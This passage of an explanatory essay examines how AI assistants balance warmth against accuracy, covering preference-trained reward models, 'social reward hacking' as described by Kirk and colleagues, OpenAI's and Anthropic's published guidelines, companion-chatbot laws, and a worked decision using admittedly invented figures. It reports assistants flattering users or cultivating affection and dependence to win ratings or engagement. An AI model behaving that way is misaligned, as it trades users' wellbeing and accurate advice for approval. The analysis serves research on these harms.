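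Training on people's preferences can undo this work. Suppose raters compare a warm reply that contains an error with a plain, correct one. A quarter of the time, they notice the error and choose the correct reply. The rest of the time, they choose the warm reply in 70 per cent of cases. The warm reply therefore wins 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5 per cent, of the comparisons.

Developers commonly train a second model to turn such choices into scores. In the standard method, one reply outscores another by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of comparisons it wins. The wrong reply here scores higher by ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1, so training pushes the assistant towards it. If fact-checkers helped the raters notice the error 80 per cent of the time, the wrong reply would win only 14 per cent of comparisons and score about 1.8 lower than the correct one.

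Developers can also score warmth and accuracy separately, but adding the two scores lets a very warm reply make up for a mistake. They could instead give credit for warmth only when the facts are right. The man's warm correction would then score highest, the cold correction somewhat lower, and the warm agreement zero. This works for questions with checkable answers. A message to someone whose mother is dying can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers would still need judgements from clinicians and evidence of how users fared afterwards.

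### Why first impressions favour warmth

People who rate a reply right after reading it know whether it was pleasant, but they often don't know whether the advice was right, and they can't know whether they will depend on the assistant a month later. Ratings from a single session therefore capture most of the pleasure of warmth and few of its harms. Novelty adds to the bias, since the relationship-seeking assistants' lead in engagingness shrank during the steering-vector trial.

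OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company admitted it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A better test would randomly assign people to different styles and compare the groups after several weeks. Developers could ask whether users had acted on good advice, how much time they had spent with friends, and whether they were glad to have used the assistant as much as they did. This takes longer than collecting thumbs-up ratings, and a new model may replace the old one before the results arrive. After a release, though, a developer could leave a small random share of users on the previous style and keep comparing them with everyone else.

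Companies are in the best position to run such tests because serious dependence is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show heightened attachment. At that rate, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The month-long trials had between about 1,000 and 2,000 participants in total, so they could easily have missed a doubling.

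### Present comfort and longer-term interests

Even a long trial needs a standard for what counts as a good outcome. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals people give it. Standard methods treat those goals as fixed and use people's feedback to correct the system. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a long relationship with an assistant can change both the goals and the feedback. Someone who has grown fond of an assistant may want more of its company and judge its advice less strictly, so its ratings could rise even if its help doesn't improve.

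Socioaffective alignment therefore means judging an AI system by how it and its user influence each other over time. Kirk and colleagues see "social reward hacking" as the main danger. In ordinary reward hacking, a system finds an unintended way to score well, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system gets longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings through flattery or affection, at the expense of the user's wellbeing. This can happen without anybody intending it, though some companies may welcome it. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking "how can you not fall in love with that?" about a companion that is always there and never criticises.

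Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a single user. The first is between present comfort and later growth, as when a student wants an essay written tonight but also hopes to become a better writer. The second concerns autonomy, because people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, and it can be hard to tell whether a changed preference is still their own. The third is between the comfort of an AI companion and the effort of human relationships. An assistant that never disagrees may leave people less able to handle compromise and conflict with others. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes add friction, which might mean requiring the student to attempt a paragraph before getting help.

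The steering-vector trial, which Kirk also led, lends this argument some support, because relationship-seeking increased demand for AI companionship without an obvious benefit to health. But the essay offers no rule for how much weight to give the future, and it acknowledges that a legitimate change of preference is hard to distinguish from undue influence.

That leaves room for paternalism. Imagine a widow of 80 who enjoys an hour each evening with an affectionate companion app. She knows it is software, sees her daughter on Sundays and does not want to join a club. A developer who made the app less affectionate for the sake of her long-term interests would take away something she values and might not replace it. Adults can spend their evenings watching soap operas without proving that it is good for them, and she may value the companionship for its own sake.

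Unlike a soap opera, however, an AI companion adapts to each user, and the company behind it may profit from keeping that user talking. The writer Jasmine Sun argues in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* that people "want self-destructive things" and that companies like OpenAI have strong incentives to provide them. The grief of GPT-4o's users is evidence that they valued the model, but it doesn't prove that the model was good for them.

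Askell and colleagues propose a useful test of whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant. The widow probably would, but someone who keeps cancelling plans to talk to a chatbot, and wishes he didn't, would not. The test is weaker if the relationship has already shaped the person's judgement, so it would help to ask people before they start using a companion and again after a week or two without it. The test also gives developers more reason to limit what an assistant does unasked, such as declaring affection, than what a well-informed adult may request.

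### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a version in which the assistant's default style is warm, empathetic and helpful, and can adapt to the user. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the assistant may not engage in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, or escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative.

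Neither users nor outside developers can override the rule on relationships. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone, by contrast, is a default that can shift with the conversation. Defaults on truthfulness change only if someone explicitly asks. A user who writes affectionately might therefore get a more affectionate reply, but the facts in it should stay the same.

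OpenAI illustrates the limit with the example of a user who feels a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the assistant sympathizes, offers to talk and asks what would help most. In the forbidden one, it says it wishes it could hold the user and adds, "You are so special to me." The approved reply doesn't mention friends or family, so OpenAI evidently doesn't expect every kind message to direct the user to other people. But when another user is thinking of cutting off all their friends, the approved reply suggests telling those friends how the user feels.

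Another example shows how hard it is to be both warm and firm. A user who shows no distress writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply calls this interesting, explains that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks about times when the pattern failed. It doesn't agree with the user, but it never says plainly that newscasters can't read minds. Some clinicians might favour this gentle questioning, while a reader worried about sycophancy might find it too soft.

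Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is stricter about honesty. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid even the white lies that many people consider polite, and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Their example is someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but it can comfort the owner by choosing which true things to emphasise. It can point out that hindsight brings a clarity they lacked at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

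On dependence, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support. They also consider moralising and paternalism disrespectful, and they think an unhelpful answer has downsides and isn't automatically safe.

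Both companies say they don't want to exploit attachment for money. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Anthropic says it wants to avoid exploiting users' emotions for engagement or revenue. Outsiders can't easily check these commitments because companies don't publish everything they reward in training.

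An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in the model, which the company can train and test independently. The evidence supports separating the two as a goal. Some recent models resist pressure without being cold, but Ibrahim and colleagues made their models more sycophantic when they tried to change only the tone. Developers therefore have to test for that side effect whenever they change a model's tone.

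Developers' stated aims also differ from how their models behave. OpenAI says the Model Spec is a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models, and has published tests of how well the models follow it. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post on the blog Reservoir Samples, OpenAI's Joanne Jang writes that a model's behaviour reflects both deliberate design decisions and the unintended ways those decisions generalise.

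Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* gives 18 as the minimum age for using Claude, while OpenAI allows users from 13. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) promises to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and to encourage offline relationships. It says ChatGPT should take extra care with romantic role-play and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI was also introducing a system that estimates users' ages and applies the teenage protections when the estimate is uncertain.

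### Legal duties and privacy controls

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. The law defines them as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots are exempt, but a general assistant might qualify. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referrals to crisis services.

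If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human, and the operator must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires regular reminders for users of all ages.

These laws let developers decide how warm to make their chatbots. The reminders they require may achieve less than legislators hope, because people can grow closer to a chatbot and confide in it even when they know it is software.

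The users Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted more control over when and how a chatbot expresses empathy, and safer handling of their data. These requests are related because a factual tone can help protect privacy, as it did in Wang's experiment on legal advice. A refund service could use that tone by default and ask for each fact it needs instead of inviting the customer's whole story.

ChatGPT also has temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history and which OpenAI doesn't use for training. But in 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for several months. It is therefore safer for developers to collect less data than to promise to delete it later.

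### A worked decision

A developer who has accepted all these duties still has to decide how warm to be. Suppose the choice is between a plain style and a warm one. For every 10,000 users, the warm style leads *B* more people to get help they need and makes *D* more people dependent. The developer must also judge *w*, how bad one case of dependence is compared with the good of one person getting help. The net benefit of warmth is then *B* − *wD*. The numbers here are invented.

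| Users | Extra people who get help (*B*) | Extra people who become dependent (*D*) | Harm of each case of dependence (*w*) | Net benefit of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 30 | 10 | 2 | +10 |
| Teenagers | 30 | 20 | 3 | −30 |
| People in crisis | 400 | 100 | 0.5 | +350 |

Dependence counts for more among teenagers because they are still learning how to form relationships, and for less among people in crisis because getting help might save their lives. On these figures, the developer should choose the warm style for the general public and people in crisis, and the plain style for teenagers. The result for the general public is sensitive to *w*. Warmth is worthwhile for them only if *w* is below *B*/*D*, which is 3, so a developer who thought dependence was four times as bad as getting help is good would choose the plain style.

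Teenagers might do better with a third style, one that is warm but makes no claims of friendship and encourages them to talk to people they trust. Suppose this style leads 25 more teenagers to get help and makes 5 dependent. Its net benefit is then 25 − 3 × 5, or +10, which is higher than that of either the plain style or ordinary warmth.

An assistant often can't tell who is writing. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best policy for the group as a whole. If 90 per cent of a general assistant's users are ordinary adults, 9 per cent are teenagers and 1 per cent are in crisis, the net benefit of ordinary warmth is 0.90 × 10 − 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 350, or about +10. The 1 per cent in crisis account for more than a third of this total. Ordinary warmth would do more harm than good on a homework site where almost 90 per cent of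 the users are teenagers.

The right balance also depends on the task. Suppose the 10,000 adults are asking about medicines, and the warm style leads 15 more of them to act on a wrong answer. If each mistake does as much harm as getting help does good, the net benefit falls from +10 to −5, and the plain style is better. If better training cuts the 15 mistakes to 5, the net benefit is +5, and the warm style is better again.

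The calculation so far leaves out enjoyment. If 2,000 of the adults enjoy the warm style, and each person's enjoyment is worth only a hundredth as much as getting help, that adds 20 to the total, which is enough to reverse the decision about medicines even with all 15 mistakes. A developer who counts small pleasures will therefore often favour warmth, while one who counts only serious benefits and harms may not. Whether to count them is an ethical choice, so measuring *B* and *D* more precisely won't settle it.

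### What to measure before and after release

Developers already track some relevant outcomes. Anthropic has published results on how Claude handles sycophancy and conversations about self-harm. OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety risk, and clinicians helped it define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. A fuller set of measures would also cover the benefits of warmth and the harm of coldness.

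Before release:

- **Accuracy under emotion:** errors on the same questions when the user is neutral, sad or confident of a wrong answer.
- **Sycophancy and coldness:** separate failure rates for each, in conversations long enough for the user to push back.
- **Relationship-seeking:** how often the assistant claims feelings, declares affection or discourages someone from leaving.
- **Referrals:** how often it misses a person who needs urgent help, and how often it sends someone elsewhere needlessly.
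- **Reliance:** how often people in a randomised test accept its right answers and its wrong ones.

After release, comparing randomly assigned styles over at least a month:

- **Help-seeking:** the share of distressed volunteers who contact a doctor, a service or a friend, and whether they recover.
- **Dependence and human contact:** distress when the assistant is unavailable, time spent with other people, and whether users endorse how much they use it.
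- **Disclosure:** how many sensitive details people reveal that the task didn't require.
- **Uneven effects:** all of these outcomes for teenagers, isolated people and the heaviest users, as well as the average.
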